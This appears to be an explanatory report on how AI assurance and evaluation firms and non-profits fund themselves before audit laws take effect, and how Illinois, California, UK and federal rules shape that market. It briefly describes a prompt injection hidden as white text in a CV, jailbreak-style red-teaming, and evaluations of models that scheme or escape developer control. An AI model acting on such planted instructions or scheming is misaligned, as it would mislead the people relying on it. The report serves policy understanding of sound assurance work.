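# How AI assurance firms fund themselves before the law requires audits

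## What AI assurance firms sell and which laws require it

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether people can trust an AI system, or the company behind it, in specific respects. Assurance providers, the organisations that do this, may be businesses, charities or university groups. Some test models or try to make them fail. Others audit companies that build or use AI, certify that a company follows a standard, or sell software that helps companies comply with AI rules.

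Many AI assurance firms opened before any law required anyone to hire them. Their founders expected such a law, and the firms have had to find other customers and funding in the meantime. By December 2026, this expectation had been partly met. An Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028, while California's new framework for AI auditors makes hiring one voluntary. People in the field disagree about whether the long wait is good for the firms or for the quality of their checks. The disagreement is partly about what the firms sell, because some products have buyers without a legal requirement and others have few.

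### The products

A retailer might want to use a model that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, while a developer might be about to release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). Both can buy much the same types of service from AI assurance firms, but the work they receive is rather different.

The simplest product is an evaluation, a test of what a system can do or tends to do. For the retailer, a provider might run several thousand old job applications through the model, compare how often it shortlists men and women with similar experience, and then swap names or postcodes to see whether the ranking changes. The retailer gets the measurements and a description of the method. For the developer, the provider would measure dangerous abilities, such as how much the model can help someone build a biological weapon or how much of a cyberattack it can carry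 out without human direction. The developer can compare the scores with its own limits before deciding whether to release the model.

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave. The retailer's red team might hide a line of white text in a CV that tells the model to rank that applicant first. The developer's red team would look for prompts that get the model to answer requests it normally refuses. The buyer receives a list of the attacks that worked, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce them and fix the flaws. A test that finds no successful attacks is harder to interpret, because a different team, or the same team with more time, might have found some.

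Few companies outside the AI industry know this product by name. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Of these, 98 percent were familiar with risk assessments, 94 percent with performance testing, 94 percent with compliance audits, 62 percent with bias audits and 35 percent with red-teaming. Specialised providers' main customers were in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where companies already pay for similar checks.

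*AI Assurance*, from the DRCF, the forum in which UK regulators coordinate their work on digital matters, treats an audit as one of several forms of assurance, although people often use the two words interchangeably. An audit determines whether a firm complies with laws or industry standards, so it needs stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. An auditor at the retailer would look at the model's results and also at how the hiring staff use the ranking, who can overrule it and what records the company keeps. At the developer, the auditor might check whether the company kept the commitments in its published safety policy.

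An audit's value depends heavily on what the auditor can see. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes levels of access ranging from reading the relevant documents to "white box" access, which lets the auditor examine the system's inner workings. Companies often withhold material to protect trade secrets, and some have never collected the records an auditor would want. There are technical ways to protect trade secrets during an audit. The UK's AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, which are closed computing environments where an outsider can test a model without taking anything away.

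A certificate is a statement that a company, process or product meets a published standard, and the buyer gets a mark to show customers. For example, a retailer that uses an AI model in hiring could seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The certificate would attest that the retailer has a working system for managing its AI, but not that the hiring model is fair, and a job applicant who saw the mark could easily miss the difference. A frontier AI developer could obtain the same certificate, which would also cover how the company manages its AI rather than the models themselves.

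An accreditation body checks that certifiers are competent and impartial. In the UK this is UKAS, the national accreditation service. In November 2024 DSIT found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the UK, and by September 2025 UKAS was only piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. Individual auditors have no recognised qualification either. According to techUK, the technology industry's trade association, the sector has no agreed competency framework and no professional body to set standards (*DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*). Buyers therefore have little besides reputation to judge auditors by.

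Compliance software is the least like an inspection, because the vendor does not vouch for anyone. The retailer subscribes and gets a register of the AI systems it runs, questionnaires that match each system to the rules that apply, document templates, and a place to keep evidence for regulators and auditors. A frontier developer could use the same sort of tool to prepare for an audit. The software is not always sound. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that 38 percent of the AI governance tools it reviewed mentioned, recommended or included problematic metrics that could cause harm.

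Many providers sell these things in bundles, along with training and advice. Larger providers tend to audit the system's whole life cycle and give tailored recommendations, while smaller ones tend to offer governance audits, which need less contact with the system itself. DRCF reports that many providers also offer remedies for the weaknesses they find, although the company with the model remains responsible for carrying them out. A firm that audits the retailer's hiring model may well also sell the retailer a remedy for any fault it finds.

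### The size of the market

The UK has the best measurements. The consultancy Frontier Economics, working for DSIT, estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK in 2024 and that this work contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they use to produce it, so it is smaller than sales. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), published by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants, mistakenly describes the £1.01 billion as revenue.

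Only 84 of the 524 suppliers specialise in assurance. The largest group is AI developers, with 225. Another 182 are diversified firms that sell assurance alongside other services, and 33 are companies that adopt AI and do assurance in-house. Non-profits, universities and research institutes also do this work, but the count excludes them because they do not sell it commercially.

The 84 specialists account for £0.36 billion of the total, a little over a third. The average is about £4.3 million per firm, but a few larger firms probably raise it, since DSIT describes the specialists as mostly micro, small and medium-sized businesses. These companies have the most at stake in a future audit law. A 2023 government survey of the whole AI sector found only 17 of them. DSIT takes the increase to 84 as evidence of fast growth. It probably is, but the later study looked specifically at assurance, so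 it probably also found firms that the 2023 survey had missed.

In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT refers to more than 524 companies operating in the market, but elsewhere to an estimated 161 "UK-based assurance firms", a figure it attributes to the same 2024 research. It does not explain the difference. The wording suggests that 161 counts only suppliers based in the UK and that the larger figure adds foreign firms that sell there. If so, the 161 would consist of the 84 specialists, all of them UK-based, and 77 others. Anyone comparing the UK with another country should check which count they are using.

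The forecasts for 2035 differ because they rest on different assumptions. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* forecasts £6.53 billion if the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even with many of today's barriers still in place. The £18.8 billion forecast in the 2025 roadmap assumes that the barriers to widespread AI adoption are removed. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, the lower figure implies growth of about 18 percent a year for eleven years and the higher one about 30 percent. Ministers blurred this distinction in the foreword to the 2024 study, where they promised growth beyond £6.53 billion "if action is taken", although Frontier Economics had offered that sum as roughly what would happen anyway. Neither forecast includes a stated assumption that the law will require anyone to buy assurance.

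### What the law requires

The firmest audit requirement so far is in Illinois, where Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315, or the Illinois Act) on July 6, 2026. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden. The Act covers few companies. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it requires audits only of a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

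The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. This definition does not cover an unfair hiring model, however many applicants it rejects.

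A large frontier developer must have an independent third party audit it every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that fails to have the audit done can be fined at most $1 million the first time and at most $3 million each time after that. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

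Levi and colleagues say the audit covers compliance with the Act and the internal controls behind that compliance. One of the Act's main duties is for developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The auditor will therefore largely check the developer against its own rules. Levi and colleagues mention no duty to judge whether those rules are strict enough, so a developer that faithfully follows a lax framework could receive a clean report.

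The audit requirement takes effect about a year and a half after the law's signing. MultiState, a policy-tracking firm, treats this gap in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) as time for the safety community to build the auditing expertise that the law will need. Assurance firms may also get some early work during this period, since Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the first required one.

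Other frontier AI laws require disclosure but not audits. The Illinois Act borrows much of its content from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Those two laws require developers to assess their own risks, publish frameworks and reports, and notify the state of serious incidents. New York's legislators removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act, and Virginia ordered a study instead of requiring audits.

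The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), puts parts of the European Union's AI Act in the same group because they too rely on what developers disclose about themselves. Other parts of the Act may still require outside checks. DSIT reports that UK customers increasingly look to foreign laws, such as the EU AI Act and New York's bias audit law, when buying assurance. Such laws matter far more to the imaginary retailer than the Illinois Act does.

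California went furthest in setting up a system for AI auditors, but it doesn't require any company to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text beneath a summary of an earlier, more ambitious version. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to work out how auditors can apply to become independent verification organisations, or IVOs. An IVO is an AI auditor that the agency has designated because it has demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider whether an applicant has the technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. An IVO may charge that company reasonable market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.

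The statute states that it does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to engage an IVO or undergo an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that it was audited under one of the standards identified through the new process is relevant but not conclusive. A company that fears lawsuits might pay for an audit, but its lawyers could not promise that the audit would protect it.

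A companion law, AB 1405, requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars anyone outside the registry from offering, selling or conducting a covered audit from that date, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with California law. Registered auditors must pay an annual fee, show their registration number in advertising, sign and date their reports, and turn down work where a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not seek or accept a job with the assessed company during the audit. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these requirements because they already answer to the state's accountancy board. Neither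 law requires companies to buy an audit.

In Britain, too, the measures aimed at the industry are voluntary. In 2024 DSIT repeated the government's intention to place binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems. Its 2025 roadmap included no requirement to buy an audit. Instead, DSIT chose to convene a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and it judged the market too young for a regulated professional body.

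Congress could still overturn many of the American rules. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft provided for IVOs at federal level and would have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call (2026) reported that a document from Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the bill.

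The two sponsors and four colleagues then introduced the proposal's frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Under the bill, a federal under secretary would license and oversee the IVOs, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Only "very large" frontier developers would have to undergo IVO assessments, a narrower class than the large developers to whom the bill's other duties apply. The assessors would have a harder question to answer than auditors in Illinois. They would judge whether a developer's framework adequately mitigates catastrophic risk, according to the summary on the legislation tracker BillTrack50, and so could find fault with the framework itself. The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in several areas, including auditing, according to the same summary.

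In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That month, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026, citing Reuters). If Congress passed the House bill before January 2028, the Illinois duty would probably lapse before the first compulsory audit, and a federal duty covering fewer companies would replace it.

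## How the firms are funded before audits are compulsory

The Illinois audit duty begins in January 2028 at the earliest. Until then, assurance providers must pay their staff with donations, fees from developers that hire them by choice, venture capital, government money or the profits of another business. Many combine several sources. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme (pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate), started with a philanthropic grant, charges the companies it works for, and raised money from investors in 2026.

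Little of this money openly depends on a future audit law. The start-ups with the largest known investments mostly argue that companies will want their products even without one. AVERI, an institute that wants outside audits of every frontier developer, is a charity and does not plan to become a large auditor itself.

### Donations

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own and whether their developers might lose control of them. Its first large institutional gift came in October 2024 from the Audacious Project, a TED funding initiative that brings together foundations and wealthy individuals. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports a total of about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR.

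The donors expect a public service in return. According to The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024), the aim is that by 2027 any new AI system can undergo rigorous safety evaluations before its release. METR and RAND can develop the tests and help others run them, but they cannot make a developer submit a model, so companies could still release untested models even if the project achieves its aim.

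METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute also supports it. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. It does accept a significant number of free tokens, the units in which developers meter model use, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

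The companies that METR assesses donate the tokens. If a developer took offence at a report and stopped donating, METR could buy access to that developer's public models like any other customer. It could not buy access to an unreleased model unless the developer agreed. Refusing cash therefore makes METR less dependent on the developers, but it still needs their cooperation.

METR has become stricter about who may donate. In *FYI*, a fundraising appeal from around 2025, it was willing to accept gifts from individual employees of AI developers if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR listed this among its conflicting incentives. Its current rule, in *Why donate?*, excludes any donation that a frontier company's employee makes or directs. The ban on directing donations prevents employees from giving through a fund that somebody else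 runs.

Under the earlier rule, employees of AI companies could have supplied almost half of METR's budget. These employees often hold shares in their company, which could lose value if a damning evaluation delayed a launch. But the new rule also has a drawback, because it excludes people who understand the technology, have money and may worry about the risks. In the same appeal, METR described hiring as the main limit on its work and said that fundraising partly limited hiring, because AI companies were offering researchers so much money.

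The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts it from their other employees and from former employees, much as METR once did. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026. By then it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. Brundage told Kahn that the employee donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, though Brundage has a reason to see his donors favourably.

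AVERI takes free model access too. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered it API credits, which pay for the use of a model through its developer's programming interface. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that Microsoft had joined the list by August 2026. In Europe, this kind of access is becoming less dependent on developers' goodwill. Kahn notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing.

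Other donors to AVERI include the grant-makers Halcyon Futures and Coefficient Giving, and no donor provides a majority of the money. One donor, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, has a commercial interest in audits because it would probably sell more certificates if they became normal. Brundage told Kahn that AIUC gave money because "they see the value of auditing" for checking compliance with the standards they write.

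Several of these organisations rely on the same few donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports AVERI, the safety research group FAR.AI and Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and builds tests for models. Under its old name, it also helped to start Apollo (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both support METR, FAR.AI and Epoch.

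Epoch AI has depended on one donor for nearly all its donated money. Its *Funders* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, totaling about $47.8 million, the largest of which was $22.7 million in October 2026. The other listed donations with a stated value total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving has supplied roughly 96 percent of the total. The true share is a little lower, because Epoch leaves out gifts below $70,000 and gives no figure for one from Schmidt Sciences.

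A provider funded by donations can survive without an audit law for as long as its donors keep giving. Epoch's funding depends mostly on one grant-maker. METR has more supporters, so losing any one of them would probably do less damage.

### Fees from AI developers

When a charity tests a commercial model for free, its donors are paying for a service to the developer. In the summer of 2026, AVERI helped to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, and Brundage said that AVERI took no compensation, according to MINT Research. Google received a confidential report on the results. The public got a description of the method, which other auditors may be able to use, but no safety score. Donors might reasonably think the pilot was a good use of their money because it showed that such a test is possible, but they might be less willing to fund repeated tests of the same kind.

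FAR.AI commits on its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, to charging for-profit developers market rates where practical, "to avoid subsidizing private actors". Governments, standards bodies and like-minded non-profits may get its help for free. To stay independent, FAR.AI limits its revenue from for-profit developers, and from charities acting on their behalf, to 10 percent of its total revenue each year. It also promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from developers.

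This policy works only if somebody else provides the other 90 percent. FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025. It plans to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, set up a technical governance team and train newcomers to the field. By 2028 it hopes to make three to five major technical breakthroughs and influence the safety standards that frontier developers adopt. Donors are paying mainly for research, and commercial testing is a sideline.

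One of FAR.AI's main funders is the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers. Some developers' money may therefore reach FAR.AI through grants as well as fees. The 10 percent limit covers charities that act for developers, but FAR.AI does not say whether it counts the AI Safety Fund as one.

Paid work is also harder to publish. FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights that do not reveal confidential information, and it has turned down contracts that would have restricted this right. But it signs non-disclosure agreements and often cannot comment on its tests of unreleased models. It may also give the client the intellectual property in the work. This paid work therefore resembles consulting, and outsiders may learn little from it.

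Apollo Research defends fees more strongly. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. Apollo wants evaluation to become a normal industry in which evaluators earn a proper income, and it presents these fees as the best arrangement available until the field is mature enough for others. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

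Unlike FAR.AI's limit, these rules cover the terms of payment rather than the amount. Apollo's published norms set no ceiling on how much of its income may come from one developer. There are only a few frontier developers, so losing a single contract could hurt a firm, even if no contract tied payment to the result. METR avoids this problem by not charging developers, but its donors then cover costs that the developers could easily afford.

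Epoch AI combines the two approaches. It is funded mainly by grants but has also done work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Its work for OpenAI included developing FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing models, and auditing the benchmark's data in 2026. It evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, again to avoid subsidising its partners, and puts any profit into its mission, chiefly its public research. It asks for full editorial independence over anything it publishes from such work.

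Epoch also has an unusual source of income. It invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI companies as part of a diversified portfolio, because it expects these shares to do well in the scenarios where its research matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a research institute, but it would be awkward for an auditor, which would own a small piece of the industry whose safety it was judging.

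### Venture capital

In January 2026, Apollo left the charity that had hosted it and became a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit and take investment but also has a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it at scale. The venture firm 50Y led a seed round, the first stage of outside investment. Apollo described the round as oversubscribed, but its announcement does not give the amount raised.

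Seed investors generally hope that a company will become many times larger, and a few frontier developers buying evaluations could hardly support that growth. So Apollo has set up a separate team to build products, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents. Apollo will sell these first to companies that are ahead in developing or using agents, and later to a broader market. Philanthropy will still fund some of its governance work and research.

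The change raised the question of who would own the research that donors had paid for. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property and bought it from the non-profit at that price. The non-profit is to spend its remaining funds on its original mission. Apollo also reserved one of the three seats on its board for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. It will reserve a second seat if the board expands to six. Mission directors would hold a third of the seats in either case, so the other directors could outvote them unless the company's rules give mission directors extra powers.

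Apollo expects frontier AI safety to become a large market and says it intends to shape that market. Its stated reasons for the forecast are that AI will become more capable and spread through the whole economy. It does not base the forecast on a future audit law.

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, runs simulated cyberattacks to test how well AI models can attack computer systems and how well they withstand attacks themselves. In September 2025, the company announced $80 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and said that its annual revenue had already reached millions of dollars (Irregular, 2025). It works with OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes its work as "not about governance or theory" but about practical tools for stopping threats. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* justifies the investment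 by arguing that AI agents are changing how companies work and that keeping those agents secure is a huge and continuing task.

Gray Swan, another AI security company, raised $40 million in a Series A, the round that usually follows the seed. It sells software that protects AI systems while they run and a tool that continuously attacks them to find weaknesses. It also runs an online community of red-teamers, whose discoveries feed into both products. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* explains that the firm led the round with Wing Venture Capital because it believes the lack of an agreed way to secure AI agents is holding back companies that want to use them. Snowflake, a data software company, is a business partner of Gray Swan and has invested in it through its venture arm.

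AIUC is the smallest of the three by money raised. It launched publicly in July 2025 with a $15 million seed round led by NFDG, the investment firm of Nat Friedman, a former GitHub chief executive. Goldman's *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025) reports that Friedman had seen customers hesitate to adopt GitHub's AI coding assistant because of worries about intellectual property, and had been looking for an AI insurance start-up for a couple of years. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman that top-down regulation was "hard to get right" but that voluntary promises from AI companies were not enough. Insurance would give companies a financial reason to be careful. Sourcery's *Nat Friedman Leads $15M Seed in AIUC*, which summarises an interview with Kvist, adds that he was building a private market because he did not expect regulation to come fast enough.

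These three firms raised $135 million in total, about 18 times what AVERI had at its launch. Their founders and investors publicly gave commercial reasons for the funding, saying that customers fear attacks, leaks and costly mistakes, though they may have said more about regulation in private. AIUC also benefits from existing rules, since its standard draws on the EU AI Act and a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A lawyer who helped write the standard told Goldman that legal uncertainty was holding companies back and that they needed a single standard to follow. Still, there is little public evidence that venture capitalists funded these firms mainly as a bet on compulsory audits.

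Their ties to AI developers are closer than METR would allow. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, invested in AIUC, and Kvist used to work at Anthropic. Friedman joined Meta's AI division soon after making the investment. METR would turn down even a small donation from a junior employee at either company. According to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*, Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. Gray Swan also advertises that every major frontier lab trusts it. Such ties probably help a young firm win customers and understand their systems, but they would be harder to defend if the same firm had to publish a formal opinion on OpenAI.

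AIUC's conflict of interest comes partly from its range of products. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Separate auditors collect the evidence and write the reports, but the company seeking certification chooses its auditor. AIUC has a reason to keep the standard demanding, since it could lose money on policies for unsafe agents, but it also has a reason to certify many agents, since the company behind each one is a potential insurance customer.

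Venture investors usually get their money back when somebody buys the company or when it lists its shares. Several firms that test AI systems have already found buyers. Cisco announced a deal to buy Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Check Point, a computer security company, announced one to buy Lakera in 2025. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for red-teaming AI applications. None of these sales depended on an audit law, so investors can profit from AI testing even if audits never become compulsory.

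These sales are less encouraging for anyone hoping to build a supply of independent auditors. A security company that buys a testing firm may keep the team and sell its work as one feature of a larger product. A tester owned by OpenAI cannot give an independent opinion on OpenAI, and OpenAI's competitors may hesitate to show it their systems. OpenAI's ownership would also count against the tester if it applied to become an independent verification organisation in California.

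### Government money

Governments pay for some assurance work without requiring companies to buy any. In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT set aside £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund to help develop new ways of assuring AI systems. Divided equally among Britain's 84 specialist firms, that would be about £131,000 each, which might pay for one or two researchers for a year. A grant that size could help a firm develop a new test, but it would not sustain the firm until audits became compulsory.

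DSIT is interested in safety, but it also hopes that assurance will grow into a large British industry, so it has reason to fund methods that companies can sell. Developers of a test for a serious danger might therefore struggle to get its support if no customer worries about that danger.

Other public bodies buy expertise directly, as the European AI Office does through its contract with METR. Epoch AI has advised the same office and DSIT, and has done research for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Irregular works with the British government on testing the cyber capabilities of frontier models. The governments get technical knowledge they would struggle to build up themselves, partly because AI companies pay the same specialists so well.

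Contracts to advise regulators can also create a conflict of interest. The European AI Office oversees developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, and the organisations that advise it also work with some of those developers. A provider might help a regulator choose a test and then run that test for a company the regulator oversees, so it would have an interest in recommending a method it already knows how to run. METR says its European contract brings in only a small part of its income, so it has less at stake than a firm that relied on such work.

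### Accounting and certification firms

Large accounting firms, consultancies and certification bodies can wait longest for audits to become compulsory, because they already have customers for other services. Brundage told Kahn that existing accounting, auditing, assurance and testing firms could move into AI safety audits, or that start-ups could do the work. In Britain's wider assurance market, diversified firms already outnumber specialists by more than two to one.

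Suppose an accounting firm with revenue of £1 billion opened an AI audit practice and lost £5 million a year on it, or half a percent of its revenue. The partners could accept the loss in order to be ready for a mandate, or to keep clients who might otherwise take their questions about AI elsewhere. The same loss would exceed the gross value added of the average British specialist and would probably put it out of business.

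Established firms also meet some of the new laws' requirements. Accountants know the auditing standards that the Illinois Act prescribes, and California exempts some of them from part of its rules for AI auditors. But few accountants have the expertise in frontier safety that Illinois also requires. Brundage suggested to Kahn that audit teams could combine people from an accounting firm, a cybersecurity testing firm, an AI safety non-profit and a university. Such teams would give the specialists work, though perhaps as junior partners to another firm.

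An accounting firm that also does tax or consulting work for an AI developer has more to lose by giving it a bad report, because the developer might take that work elsewhere. Zeltser describes a related pressure in the market for SOC reports, in which auditors assess how well a supplier protects its customers' data. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and some have promised fast, easy audits, which has threatened the credibility of the reports. He warns that the auditors who collect evidence for AIUC's certificate could face the same temptation.

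### The sources of money compared

Many providers belong in more than one row of this table. Apollo, for example, has donors, paying developers and investors.

| Source of money | Main customer | What happens if no mandate comes | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations (METR, AVERI, most of Epoch AI's income) | The public and governments, which use the published findings | The work continues for as long as donors renew their grants | Dependence on a few donors, and on developers for free access to models |
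| Fees from developers (Apollo Research, part of the income of FAR.AI and Epoch AI) | A small number of frontier developers | Income depends on developers continuing to buy tests voluntarily | The assessed company pays and can hire somebody else next time |
| Venture capital (Irregular, Gray Swan, AIUC, Apollo Research) | AI developers and businesses that use AI agents | The firm sells security products or insurance, finds a buyer or closes | Pressure to grow quickly, and financial or personal ties to AI developers |
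| Government money (the UK fund, contracts with METR and Epoch AI) | Regulators and public research bodies | Grants continue while ministers see a benefit, but they are too small to support the whole industry | Providers may advise a regulator on tests that they hope to sell |
| Profits from other business (accounting and certification firms) | Existing corporate clients | The firm absorbs the losses, or closes its AI practice and carries on | Fear of losing the client's other work |

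## Four views on building an assurance industry ahead of the law

People who work on AI assurance disagree about whether an industry should form before the law requires audits. Some want assessors to be ready when the requirement takes effect. Others think that customers, insurers and investors will pay for assurance anyway. A third group thinks assessors should first stop depending on money from the companies they assess, even if they grow more slowly. A fourth doubts that private audits deserve much trust yet, or at all.

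Many people hold more than one of these views. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for example, argues that private buyers have good reasons to want audits, that auditors need stricter independence, and that governments should probably step in too. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI, AIUC and Fathom, although signing the paper did not commit anyone to all of its claims.

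### Build before the law

Fathom, the organisation that sponsored California's SB 813, wants the industry to form before a disaster forces it to. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that other assurance professions mostly grew out of crises. American financial auditing, for example, got much of its current oversight after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. A profession also needs codes of conduct, agreed methods, accreditation and clear liability rules, which take years to develop. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that legal and commercial pressure will soon create demand, and that there must be companies "ready to go when the dominoes start falling".

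Early work can also produce the tests that a later law would need. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she has to work out with every client what a good result would be. One client in the car industry worried that its AI system would distract drivers, and since no test measured this, her company had to design one. But such work helps the wider industry only if firms share their methods, and Brown complained that different firms' results are still hard to compare.

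The British government also wants to build the industry before the law requires audits, through its £11 million innovation fund and voluntary code of ethics. It is less clear which law the British industry is preparing for. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, described the country's proposed AI bill as on uncertain footing. If no bill passes, British firms will have to rely on private customers and foreign laws.

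The most detailed theory behind building first comes from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who published an early version in 2019. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two weaknesses in how governments regulate AI. Legislators and officials lack the technical skill and speed to write detailed rules for it. They therefore tend to leave the details to industry standards bodies, but then engineers and companies end up deciding questions that belong to voters, such as what counts as unfair discrimination. Hadfield and Clark would divide the work differently:

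1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public confident that the roads are safe.
2. Private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits, develop ways to achieve that outcome and apply for licences. Each has to show that its method works, and the government licenses several of them.
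3. The law requires every company in the field to hire a licensed regulator. The company chooses which one and may switch.
4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and penalises violations. It gets this authority from its contract with the client and from the government.
5. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

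The private regulators would compete on cost and convenience. They should not be able to compete on leniency, because every licence requires the same outcome. But if the government checks results badly, a company can hire whichever regulator is most lenient.

Hadfield and Clark apply the theory to the danger that a frontier model might help someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce when it expected to license red-teaming companies and the deadline for developers to hire one. A group of experts would then judge the applicants. At first the experts might use only a general principle, such as that a company's tests must justify high confidence that terrorists could not get meaningful help from the model in producing certain toxins. They would decide what "high confidence" meant in practice, and add more specific requirements as they learned which tests worked.

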